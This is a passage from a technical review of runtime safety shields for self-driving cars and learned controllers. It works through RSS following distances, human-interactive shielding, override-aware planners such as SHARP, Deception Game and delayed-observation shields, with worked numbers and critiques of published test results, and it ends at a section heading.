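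*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield with a fixed gap of 20 m, which took between 0.1 s (two lanes, constant speed) and 50 s (three lanes, changing speed) to synthesise. The simulated car drives at 20 to 29 m/s. If it braked at 6 m/s² from 29 m/s behind a car holding 20 m/s, it would close the gap by 7 m. If both cars braked to a stop at that rate from those speeds, the car behind would need a gap of 37 m. A 20 m rule is therefore safe only where the traffic ahead does not stop suddenly.

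### A safety budget that sets the threshold

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a shield whose strictness changes during a trip. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield gives each action a cost, which is higher the closer the car comes to other vehicles, and sets a budget B for the total. If the car has used C of the budget after t of T steps, the next action may cost at most

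(B − C)/(T − t).

The shield lowers this limit further when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy's action exceeds the limit, the shield instead executes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the first 50 steps use 0.05 each, 7.5 remains and the limit rises to 0.15. Tomashevskiy describes the shield as becoming stricter as the budget shrinks, but the limit is the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, so it falls only if an action uses more than its limit. The budget therefore mainly corrects for actions that turn out worse than predicted, and a car that has saved most of its budget may take a large risk near the end.

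The tests ran the same learned policy with and without the shield in four highway-env tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic.

| Task | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Motorway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Junction | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |

The shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent, but collisions still occurred in every task and at every level of change. When merging in the most changeable traffic, the rate fell only from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

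The design permits collisions even if every other driver follows the rules, though Tomashevskiy does not sort the remaining collisions by cause. The guarantee limits the total cost rather than the number of collisions, and it assumes that an action within the limit always exists, which the shield has no safe set to ensure. Because the cost depends on distance, a car closing fast on stationary traffic may look safe until it is too late to brake. Even the action with the lowest predicted risk can then end in a crash.

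## Shields that rely on human drivers to brake

A car joining a busy motorway usually needs another driver to make room. A shield that guards against everything that driver could physically do, including speeding up to close the gap, will reject the merge. It will reject most turns across oncoming traffic for the same reason. Krasowski and colleagues designed a junction shield on the assumption that other vehicles might accelerate at up to 8 m/s², and the car using it reached its goal in less than a third of scenarios.

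Even extreme caution would not prevent every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. It cannot stop them from driving into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the car park. Mobileye, where the three developed their model, gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. A child on a fast electric bike could come out from behind any of them, but a car slow enough to stop for that child every time would block the street.

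A useful shield therefore has to rely on other people to behave reasonably, and its designer has to define what that means.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), translates this duty into minimum distances and required responses. A car that follows RSS should never cause a crash, though it can still be in one. Under the model's five rules, the car must not run into the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can without causing another.

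For the first rule, the safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and it assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B.

This is the earlier calculation for following another car, except that the rear car may still be accelerating while it reacts. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, with a response time of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², allowing for this acceleration increases the required gap from 44.9 m to 48.1 m. With a response time of 0.8 s, the required gap is 68.8 m.

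RSS also defines a safe sideways gap. A situation is dangerous only if both gaps are too small (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*). The car must then correct whichever gap became unsafe last. It brakes if it has come too close to a car ahead in its lane, and it stops moving sideways if it has drifted towards a car beside it.

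The car can work out its response to each vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit. This is possible because RSS never requires a car to speed up when someone approaches from behind. Speeding up could conflict with braking for the car in front. If all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rules for the direction of travel are safe and optimal.

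As in the earlier example, a larger B makes the guarantee more reliable but requires a longer gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

### How RSS is used

RSS is now part of commercial systems. Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* lists it as one of two safety frameworks behind the company's robotaxi technology. The other uses an independent "guardian" layer to check every driving decision. According to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*, Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van uses Mobileye's RSS-based driving policy and has been tested in Munich and Austin.

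*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports less favourable results. It tests RSS braking around SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, on 160 simulated routes. RSS could override the planner only if the new trajectory scored higher on a separate measure of quality. The average driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5 with RSS, but the success rate fell from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent, a loss of about 13 routes. Each route was run only once, so some of this difference could be chance. The paper also uses RSS as a baseline for its own method, which succeeded on 83.8 per cent of routes.

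*ScenePilot* (2026) calls RSS widely adopted and its safe distances intentionally conservative, which it considers desirable for guarantees on the road. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic prediction system, tries to make these distances less conservative by estimating acceleration and braking limits from recorded driving. A shield that used such estimates would allow the controller more actions, but it could underestimate how hard drivers can brake because ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops.

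Another criticism concerns responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a vehicle can help other road users by departing from the response RSS prescribes. Treating every departure as a fault would assign responsibility wrongly in such cases.

The required distances also depend on the car's computing system. Dehler and colleagues consider a car that can run its motion planner on a remote server, but the wireless link lengthens the response time. If the gap becomes too small for remote planning, the car prepares its on-board planner. It switches to that planner and brakes before the gap becomes too small for on-board planning as well. They tested this in simulation and on a real vehicle.

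They also note that distance along one lane is not enough at junctions and roundabouts, where the calculation has to use each vehicle's distance along its own path to the point where the paths cross.

### Assuming that people will brake if they have to

In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) object that RSS makes the designer specify which actions are acceptable in every kind of situation. Their shield needs only a fallback for the robot car and a "backup set" of actions for the human driver. The fallback is to brake gently without steering. The backup set contains every combination of braking at 0.5 to 1, in the simulation's units, and steering by up to π/10 (18 degrees) to either side.

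The central assumption is that a person will take some action from the backup set unless they have another plan that avoids a collision whatever the robot does, as long as the robot keeps to actions the person expects. A person with such a plan may do anything consistent with it, including accelerating or cutting in front of the robot. This assumption is weaker than assuming that people always brake for the robot, and it does not require a model of where they want to go.

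Inala and colleagues also assume that people put avoiding a collision first and take into account that the robot may use its fallback.

Inala and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "safety modulo fault", meaning that the robot will not collide with anyone who behaves as assumed. RSS uses similar assumptions to decide who caused a crash, but Inala and colleagues stress that they use "fault" only to mark the cases outside the guarantee, not to assign blame. The designer remains responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers meet.

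### Checking that both cars can stop

Before the robot executes a proposed action, the shield predicts the resulting state. It then assumes that the robot uses its fallback from then on, while the person may take any sequence of actions from the backup set. The state is "recoverable" if the two cars cannot collide and will both be at rest within a fixed number of steps. The robot executes the proposed action only if the predicted state is recoverable.

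The person could brake and steer in infinitely many ways, so the shield calculates a range for each car's position, speed and direction at every step. This technique, called abstract interpretation, may reject a recoverable state but never accepts an unrecoverable one. The published formula for the ranges allows for each car moving as far backwards or sideways in a step as it could forwards, which makes the shield more conservative than its assumptions require.

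Suppose the robot is about to enter a junction, and a driver 20 m from the robot's path is approaching at 10 m/s. If the robot went ahead and then used its fallback, it might stop in the driver's lane. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, and one who brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m. The robot may go first if the backup set contains only braking at 4 m/s² or more, but it has to wait if the set also contains braking at 2 m/s².

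The outcome depends on the weakest braking the shield assumes from the driver, whereas the RSS following distance depends on the hardest braking of the car ahead. If the shield assumes 4 m/s² and the driver brakes at only 2 m/s², the car will still be moving at 4.5 m/s when it reaches the robot's path.

The proof follows the two cars step by step, as if they took turns moving. Suppose the state is recoverable and the person acts next. If the person takes an action from the backup set, the state stays recoverable, because the check covered all such actions. If the person does something else, they must have a plan that is sure to avoid a collision. The robot then either uses its fallback, which the plan already allows for, or takes an action that has passed a new check, which makes the state recoverable again. Neither case leads to a collision, so if both cars start at rest, the argument can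 be repeated indefinitely.

The check assumes that the driver starts braking at the next step, which leaves no time to react. With a one-second reaction time, the driver in the example would need 22.5 m to stop even when braking at 4 m/s², so the robot could no longer go first.

Real drivers can take longer to react. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models drivers at a junction where a waiting car pulls out in front of them, and compares the model with people in a driving simulator. The other car starts to move when the driver is about four seconds away. In one illustrated run, the modelled driver responds 2.8 s later by braking and steering left at the same time. Much of the delay comes from uncertainty about what the other car will do. The backup set covers braking and steering together, but the check does not allow for the delay.

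### Tests with simulated and real people

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in a driving simulation with three tasks: merging from two lanes into one, crossing a junction, and turning left across oncoming traffic. In each task, the robot and the person competed to get through first.

The researchers compared three controllers, none of which was learned: the nominal controller with the shield, the same controller without it, and a cautious planner with no shield. The nominal controller was hand-written, ignored people and drove towards its goal as fast as possible. The planner predicted that people would keep their current speed and direction, and searched for a route using a large penalty for collisions.

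The simulated people followed a model in which forces push each person towards a goal and away from the robot, walls and other people. Across 100 simulations, the unshielded controller was often unsafe, and the cautious planner was sometimes unsafe and much slower. The shielded controller had no unsafe runs and took only slightly longer than the unshielded one.

However, the researchers had chosen the fallback and the backup set to be as aggressive as possible while still keeping these simulated people safe, so they had partly selected for the absence of unsafe runs. Even without this selection, a shield that failed in 3 per cent of runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

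In the second test, 18 people drove the other car with the arrow keys. Their instructions were to put safety first but to drive aggressively and try to reach the goal before the robot. This time the shielded controller had unsafe runs, though it was much safer than the unshielded controller. Compared with the cautious planner, it was much faster but somewhat less safe; Inala and colleagues describe it as "almost as safe" in a shorter version of the paper.

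The simulator moved both cars according to known equations, so errors in sensing or in the model of the robot cannot explain the unsafe runs. If the software implemented the method correctly, the human drivers must have violated at least one of its assumptions. They may have braked too late or too gently, or failed to expect the robot to stop.

The participants were at a keyboard, in no danger, and had been told to compete, so their rate of unsafe runs is a poor estimate for real roads. But the test shows that real people can violate an assumption even when every simulated person satisfies it.

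### What stricter settings would cost

Inala and colleagues reply that stricter settings, tuned to data from real drivers, would make the shield safe. In their framework, stricter settings mean a larger backup set that includes weaker braking. They did not test such settings, but a larger set would cover more drivers and make the robot wait more often.

The loss of speed could be large in dense traffic. Suppose that cars of negligible length cross the robot's path at 10 m/s, 20 m apart. A shield that assumes drivers will brake at 4 m/s² lets the robot enter during the first 0.75 s after each car passes, while the next one is still more than 12.5 m away. A shield that assumes braking at only 2 m/s² requires 25 m and never lets the robot enter. Assuming a one-second reaction time has the same effect, even with braking at 4 m/s².

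The shielded controller has more room for caution in lighter traffic, where it was much faster than the cautious planner. It could give up some speed and still be faster. It is unclear whether it would then also be safer than the planner.

Choosing the settings from data is easier than building a complete model of human driving, because the shield needs only limits on braking and steering. But these limits have to cover the least attentive drivers, who are rare in any data set. Inala and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently in a laboratory than on a street.

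A distracted driver may not brake at all, and a backup set that allowed for this would keep the robot waiting until the road was clear. The designer therefore has to exclude some drivers from the guarantee or weight possible responses by their probability, as some planners do. The case for regulation made by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applies here too, because a manufacturer that assumes other drivers will brake harder can let its car drive faster at those drivers' risk.

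### When a stop is the wrong fallback

The basic shield may stop the robot on a motorway or in the middle of a junction, so Inala and colleagues also tried two other fallbacks, both with simulated people.

On a motorway with a slip road, the fallback moved the robot towards the edge of the road before stopping. The shielded robot was always safe and much faster than the cautious planner. For the left turn, the researchers marked the junction as a zone where the robot must not stop. If the robot was already in the junction, the fallback drove it through and braked on the other side. This change prevented the stops in the junction that the original shield had sometimes caused, but the robot took slightly longer to reach the goal. The robot was always safe with both versions of the shield.

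These results show that the method works with fallbacks other than braking in a straight line. However, the proof still requires people to expect the fallback. Drivers may expect a car to slow down in front of them, but not to keep going through a junction after it has detected a danger. The tests with real people used only the braking fallback, so they provide no evidence about whether people expect other fallbacks.

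A level crossing is an even worse place to stop. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes an incident on November 17, 2026, in which the car reversed through a lowered barrier to get off the tracks. There are no reports that a train hit it. Whatever caused the stop, a fallback that leaves the car on the tracks does not end in an invariably safe state.

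Stopping can also leave cars waiting for each other. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two self-driving cars whose paths cross at a junction without signals. If each has its own safety system, both may brake in time and then wait indefinitely for the other to go. The paper proposes a roadside unit that receives each car's planned path by radio, determines which car goes first and sends new paths to the cars it classifies as unsafe.

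The method reduced safety violations by an average of 88 per cent across seven driving systems of different designs on the simulated InterDrive benchmark. It needs accurate perception and prediction. The roadside unit cannot override a human driver, so at a junction the robot would still have to rely on that person to yield or go.

A car can try to get moving again by itself. In *AutoAgent0*, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or going around an obstacle, and a rule-based program checks the resulting path before the car follows it. On simulated routes, the success rate was 83.4 per cent with this method, compared with 74.0 per cent with a conservative fallback. The average number of collisions per route was also higher, at 0.145 compared with 0.050.

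## Planning around future shield overrides

A controller that relies entirely on the shield for safety, like the one Inala and colleagues tested, keeps getting into situations where the shield has to override it. Each override hurts performance, because designers usually choose a fallback for safety alone, without regard to travel time, comfort or energy.

Hu, Nakamura and Fisac argue in *SHARP* ("Shielding-Aware Robust Planning", 2021; journal version 2022) that many overrides are avoidable. Their main example is a self-driving car trying to overtake a distracted driver. If its planner ignores the shield, it plans a quick pass, which the shield interrupts when the driver drifts too close. The car then makes a less efficient manoeuvre that the planner did not account for. SHARP includes possible overrides in the plan, so the car can hang back when one is likely. The nominal controller is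 an optimising planner, not a learned controller, and all the tests were in simulation.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three shielding methods, describes a related weakness. These shields check whether the fallback could safely take over after a proposed action, but don't consider what the planner would do next, so they can interrupt an overtaking manoeuvre that the planner would have completed safely.

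### Worst cases for the shield, likely cases for the planner

SHARP's shield uses the Hamilton-Jacobi method. In the overtaking example, the state has four variables: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed, and the sideways position of each. A state is forbidden if the cars are within 5.5 m of each other lengthwise and 2 m sideways, or if the self-driving car is over the edge of the road. The shield accounts for any action the other driver could take within limits on acceleration and sideways speed.

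The planner also needs to know which responses are likely. It uses a model from cognitive science in which people choose better actions with higher probability:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′)).

Here Q(a) measures how well action a serves the driver's aim, β measures how reliably the driver picks good actions, and the sum covers all available actions a′. If one of two actions scores 1 higher, the driver in the model chooses it with a probability of 73 per cent when β = 1 and 95 per cent when β = 3.

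The planner can't directly observe the driver's aim, which in this example is some mixture of driving in the left lane and driving in the right. It assigns probabilities to the possible aims and values of β, and updates them by Bayes' rule after each action it observes. In a simplified case, suppose both lanes start at 50 per cent, and a drift to the right has a probability of 0.6 if the driver wants the right lane and 0.2 if they want the left. One drift raises the probability of the right lane to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent. The model also allows drivers to change their minds.

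### Including the override rule in the plan

SHARP looks for the plan with the lowest expected total cost, where the action at each future step k is

uₖ = shield(xₖ, πₖ(xₖ, bₖ)).

The planner would choose πₖ based on the state xₖ and its belief bₖ about the driver at that time. The cost depends on uₖ, the action that remains after the shield checks that choice.

Suppose overtaking at once carries a penalty of 10 if all goes well and 40 if the shield intervenes, while waiting carries a penalty of 15. A planner that ignores the shield compares 10 with 15 and always overtakes at once. SHARP compares 10 + 30p with 15, where p is the probability of an override, so it overtakes at once only if p is below one in six. Its plan can also include following the driver until their intention is clearer, because later choices depend on later beliefs.

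The predictions affect only performance. If the driver does something the planner considered very unlikely, the shield still protects against it, so a bad prediction wastes time but does not weaken the safety guarantee. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) describes this as turning probabilistic safety certificates into a trade-off between performance and computation.

### A scenario tree with 70 nodes

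Solving the problem exactly would mean considering every sequence of human actions and the resulting beliefs. With two possible aims and five possible actions at each step, ten steps of 0.2 s would produce 10¹⁰ sequences but cover only two seconds.

Hu and colleagues solve an easier problem in advance, in which all uncertainty about the driver's current aim disappears after one step. This assumption lets them store the solution in a table, which provides a simple driving policy and a rough estimate of the cost beyond the end of the plan. The estimate is optimistic because real uncertainty lasts longer.

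While the car is driving, the program builds a tree of possible futures:

1. Starting from the present state, it simulates the car under the simple policy and the driver under the most likely actions. It updates the belief at each step and marks every point, or node, where the shield would intervene.
2. It returns to an existing node, preferably an early one, and simulates several other actions that the driver might take there. It keeps the one whose outcome differs most from the futures already in the tree.
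3. It repeats the second step until the tree has 70 nodes.

Most methods of this kind add the most probable branches. SHARP searches for other branches because a less likely swerve may trigger the shield.

The program then optimises the car's actions over the whole tree. To make this fast, it approximates the cars' motion with linear equations and the edge of the safe set near each marked node with a flat surface. A control barrier condition keeps the planned motion on the safe side of that surface. The car may not be able to brake or steer hard enough to meet this condition, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. The full shield still checks the action that the car executes.

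Solving the optimisation took 60 ms on average on a laptop, well within the 0.2 s step. The car carries out only the first action and then plans again.

### Tests with recorded and simulated drivers

Hu and colleagues compared SHARP with two planners that used the same shield and the same method of inferring the driver's intent. The first relied entirely on the shield for safety. The second also had a penalty for coming too close to the other car, and the researchers tuned the penalty's weight by trying a range of values.

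The experiments covered overtaking on a motorway and crossing an intersection where the other driver might stop, go straight on or turn right. Each task used 50 human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. SHARP improved planning performance by at least 16 per cent on average over the existing method, though it is not entirely clear which of the two comparison planners this means. Performance was measured by a cost function that the designer chooses, so the figure does not mean that trips were 16 per cent shorter. In the overtaking task, SHARP had lower costs and fewer overrides than the planner with the proximity penalty.

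In one run, the SHARP car stayed behind the driver in the left lane, waited for them to move right, and overtook without an override. The simple policy from the table also caused few overrides but drove more conservatively. The planner with the proximity penalty caused more overrides and took a less efficient path. Penalizing proximity is a poor substitute for predicting overrides because two cars can be close without danger.

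The recorded drivers could not react to the self-driving car, so the researchers repeated the overtaking task 50 times with a simulated driver who followed other cars with a reaction time of one second and changed lanes at random. SHARP again did better than the planner with the proximity penalty, although it assumes that people do not react to the robot. It was probably helped by the estimate of β, which falls when the driver's behavior does not fit the model, so that the predictions spread over more actions. But the simulated driver's simple car-following rule covers only a small part of how people respond in traffic.

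SHARP also assumes that the car observes the other vehicle's position and past actions perfectly. The experiments involved only one other vehicle, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of people. The simulator used a more detailed model of the cars than the four-variable model behind the overtaking shield, so the proof does not automatically cover the simulated car.

### Acting to find out what a driver intends

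A car using SHARP can wait for information but does not plan actions to obtain it. Human drivers often act to get information, for example by edging towards a gap to see whether anyone makes room. Control theorists call this dual control because each action both advances the task and gathers information.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) includes people's reactions in the planner's predictive model. In one example, a focused driver makes room for a merging robot and a distracted one does not, so the robot can start to merge and learn from the response which kind of driver it faces. The planner tests the driver only if knowing this is likely to improve the rest of the trip, because it gets no separate reward for information. Its scenario tree accounts for what each response would reveal. In simulated driving, the planner performed better than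 an existing one.

Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) combined this method with a shield and an improved version of SHARP in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*. They tested the combination in simulated traffic and on one-tenth-scale self-driving vehicles, taking override-aware planning from simulation to hardware. The planner is still an optimiser, and it learns by updating its beliefs about other agents during the drive.

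The shield limits how far such a test can go, since it blocks any approach that could become a collision in the worst case. It does not prevent the robot from inconveniencing people. If the cost function counts only the robot's own time and comfort, it adds no penalty for a nudge that makes another driver brake.

### A safe set that depends on beliefs

SHARP changes the planner and leaves the shield as conservative as before. The shield still guards against every action the driver could physically take, no matter how clearly the driver has shown their intention. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the safety analysis to account for what the robot will learn during the encounter.

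In the main example, a car approaches a person crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in either direction across the road, and the rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction only. After one second, the person could be anywhere in a 10 m stretch if the car has to allow for both possibilities, but only in a 4 m stretch if it can rule out the rider.

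The car rules out a type while its probability is below a threshold, such as 20 per cent, and restores it if the probability rises again. The analysis treats the physical state x and the belief b as one combined state z = (x, b), and calculates a value for each combination:

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in D(z) of V(F(z, u, d)) }.

This is the usual Hamilton-Jacobi equation with two changes. F updates the belief as well as the positions, and D(z) contains only the actions available to types that the car has not ruled out. (The full version also requires the car to reach its destination and allows for sensor noise.)

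The worst-case person in this calculation can deceive the car by mixing the movements of a pedestrian and a rider, which keeps the car's belief in each type near 50 per cent, and can then exploit that uncertainty. The car can respond by forcing the person to reveal their type. In one simulated run, the person alternated between the two kinds of movement for 4.4 s. The car then turned left, and the person's response showed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian could not move back quickly enough to block the way, the car turned right and passed in front.

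The guarantee depends on the inference hypothesis, which says that a person never takes an action possible only for types the car has ruled out. This is an assumption about the quality of the car's beliefs, whereas Inala and colleagues' backup set is an assumption about how people brake and steer.

### Learned policies in Deception Game

A simplified version had five state variables, few enough to solve numerically. In 1,000 trials that satisfied the inference hypothesis, the Deception Game car never failed and took 4.73 s on average to complete the task. A car that always allowed for both types also never failed but took 6.27 s. When the person could act like a type the car assigned a probability as low as 5 per cent, the Deception Game car failed in 3.3 per cent of trials, while the more cautious car still never failed.

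The full version had 18 variables, too many for the numerical method, so Hu, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the car's policy and an adversarial person's policy against each other. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the car hit the person or left the road, followed by the percentage in which it reached the 10 s time limit. Each result comes from 1,000 simulated trials.

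| Person's behaviour | Allow only for the most likely type | Ignore unlikely types | Allow for all types | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, hypothesis holds | 40.7 / 0 | 31.2 / 8.3 | 22.3 / 62.3 | 5.7 / 0.2 |
| Deceptive, hypothesis may fail | 62.5 / 0 | 51.3 / 2.3 | 8.1 / 76.3 | 36.4 / 0 |
| Adversarial, ignores the car's beliefs | 5.2 / 0 | 1.5 / 0.8 | 7.4 / 73.8 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
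| Heading for a goal, with some randomness | 10.3 / 0 | 6.0 / 8.5 | 5.2 / 49.3 | 0.5 / 0.2 |

The second method ignores unlikely types, like Deception Game, but does not plan for the possibility that they will become likely again.

Deception Game did best in three of the four rows, but its failure rate rose from 5.7 to 36.4 per cent when the person could break the inference hypothesis. The 36.4 per cent rate was more than four times that of the policy that allowed for all types, though that policy rarely finished in time. The paper also shows a run where the car recovered after the person broke the hypothesis, but such recoveries are unreliable, given the failure rate.

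The exact solution cannot fail while its assumptions hold, so the 5.7 per cent failure rate in the first row must come from errors in the learned approximation. The policy that allowed for all types had the same problem: it should have been the safest, but it failed in 22.3 per cent of the same trials. Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a theoretical guarantee for policies trained this way.

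Deception Game also applied its method to a traffic-prediction neural network trained on the Waymo dataset. The network produced 64 possible trajectories for another car, which gave the problem 200 variables. At a simulated intersection, an adversarial car could shift these predictions considerably with small movements. A planner that repeatedly replanned from the latest predictions collided with it, while the Deception Game policy slowed early and got through. Both policies got through safely when the other car's motion came from a recorded, non-adversarial driver. The test covered only one intersection.

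### Certifying the learned shield

In the 2023 tests, the learned safety policy drove the car by itself. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) treats it as a shield that takes over from a task policy when the learned value V falls too low. In the pedestrian example, the paper reports a safe rate of 94.3 per cent and a completion rate of 99.8 per cent, compared with 77.7 and 37.6 per cent for a learned shield that ignores beliefs. These figures match the first row of the table almost exactly, so they probably come from the same trials and should not count as a second confirmation. The match also suggests that "completion" means only that the trial did not time out.

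The new contribution is a statistical certificate. Hu ran 20,000 simulated encounters from random starting points inside the learned safe set, with a slightly stricter threshold for V, and 438 failed. Conformal prediction then gives 99.999 per cent confidence that at least 97.34 per cent of such encounters stay safe.

The car's inference failed in only 475 of these encounters, but 338 of those ended in a safety failure. Hu trained a classifier to predict from the starting point whether the inference would hold for the next ten seconds. The classifier rejected about 5 per cent of starting points. In 20,000 new encounters from accepted starting points, there were 107 failures, which raised the certified rate to 99.21 per cent. Raising the threshold for V could achieve the same rate, but the shield would have to reject many more starting points.

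When a starting state is rejected, Hu suggests switching to a more conservative shield or returning control to a human driver. Switching shields isn't much help unless the more conservative shield works from that state, and returning control isn't much help unless the driver is ready to take over.

The certificate covers ten seconds with one fixed adversarial policy. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, which is plausible but does not follow from the proof. Under the certificate, up to 0.79 per cent of encounters like those in the test could still end in failure. That would be far too many for a car that meets pedestrians all day, although most pedestrians are not trying to cause a crash.

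### Using the shield's values to guide a planner

Researchers have also continued to work on override-aware planning, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) calls "filter-aware motion planning", using planners that are not learned. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) combines Hamilton-Jacobi values with a planner that samples many possible trajectories. On a small remote-controlled car, it planned within its 20 ms time limit, while planners that relied only on safety penalties failed to get round a tight bend.

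*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the values in both its planner and its shield. The planner starts from random sequences of steering and acceleration and refines them in steps, penalizing sequences that enter states where a collision could become unavoidable. The shield then corrects the first action. The refinement resembles the process that diffusion models use to generate images, but it calculates each step from equations of motion and a cost function instead of a trained network.

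They tested it on simulated U-turns in front of two oncoming vehicles, which could yield, ignore the car or accelerate to block it. The planner assumed that both would hold their speed.

| Planner | Successful | Collided | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of planner with distance penalties and no shield | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s |
| DualGuard | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s |

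The test had 100 trials per planner. It did not include a version of DualShield's planner that kept the shield but removed the guidance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from anticipating the shield. Each plan took 0.78 s on average to compute, but the planner's time step was 0.1 s, so the planner would need to be about eight times faster to run in real time.

### Adjusting the shield to a learned policy

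A learned policy that maps sensor readings directly to steering has no explicit plan that a designer could add the override rule to. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, adjust the shield instead. Their nominal controller, a racing policy trained with reinforcement learning, sets steering and speed from laser scans. A separate neural network estimates how familiar the scans are. On familiar parts of the track, the shield allows its barrier function to fall by up to 55 per cent per step. As the scans become less familiar, it tightens this limit towards 8 per cent.

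Borquez and Fisac ran 60 simulated laps without a shield and 60 with each of three shields, on tracks with sharper corners than those in training. The policy crashed in 45 of the 60 laps without a shield and never crashed with one. Its lap times averaged 31.4 s with the strict shield, 30.4 s with the permissive shield and 30.2 s with the adjustable shield.

They then made the track more slippery without changing the shield's model. The policy crashed in 10 laps with the permissive shield and in none with the other two. The adjustable shield was half a second faster per lap than the strict one. The network cannot detect a slippery surface, but it made the shield stricter at sharp corners because they looked unfamiliar, and the car was most likely to slide there. It would not make the shield stricter for a slippery patch on a familiar bend. The simulated tracks had no other cars or people,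 so the results do not show whether familiarity is a useful signal when the danger comes from another driver.

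## Delayed observations and traffic laws in full driving simulators

Most of the driving shields described so far receive the positions of other vehicles instantly, and their only rule is to avoid collisions. On a real car, sensing, object detection and data transmission take time, so the shield works with old information. The car also has to obey traffic laws. Two projects addressed these problems in detailed driving simulators. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) designed shields that allow for delay and tested them in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) enforced traffic laws on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

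Neither project tested a policy trained to drive. The nominal controller in CARLA was the simulator's default driving program, which the researchers made more reckless. In Apollo, neural networks detect road users and help predict their movements, but the standard planner and controller use mainly hand-written rules and optimisation. Sun and colleagues treat both as black boxes and do not say whether they used any learned planning components.

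### What a delay hides

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop. Its measurement of the distance to a stationary lorry is 0.4 s old, and the car has travelled 6 m in that time. If the measured distance is 22 m, a shield that treats it as current will let the car hold its speed. But the lorry is only 16 m away, and even with full braking the car will hit it at 5.7 m/s. The shield's proof fails because it applies only if the car is still in the state the shield checked.

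For a stationary obstacle, the shield can calculate the 6 m from the car's own recent commands and subtract it. For a moving vehicle, it can only calculate a range of possible positions. If another car was travelling at 15 m/s when the sensors observed it, and can speed up or slow down at up to 2 m/s², it has covered between 5.84 and 6.16 m after 0.4 s. After 1.5 s it has covered between 20.25 and 24.75 m, and its speed could be anywhere from 12 to 18 m/s. The shield has to find an action that is safe in all these cases.

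### Solving the game with old information

Cano Córdoba and colleagues first assume no delay and solve the same kind of game as in the water-tank example to find the safe actions in each state. With a delay of d steps, the shield has access only to the state s from d steps ago and the d actions the car has chosen since then.

The program adds one step of delay at a time. For a delay of one step, it lists every state that could have followed s, given the car's last action, and permits only the actions that are safe in all of them. For longer delays it repeats this calculation, using the result for the next shorter delay:

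A_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) = ⋂ A_{d−1}(s′; a₂, …, a_d).

Here A_d is the set of permitted actions, a₁ is the oldest remembered action, and the intersection covers every state s′ that could follow s after a₁.

Delayed observations can make a state unsafe even if the car would always have a safe action there with current information. For example, a car near a junction might have to brake if the other car is moving fast and accelerate if it is moving slowly. If the delayed observations don't show which is true, neither action is safe in both cases. The program removes such states before it considers a longer delay, because a car that cannot stay safe with a short delay cannot do so with a longer one. This keeps the game small enough to solve in practice, although in the worst case the computation time still grows exponentially with the delay.

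### Choosing a correction

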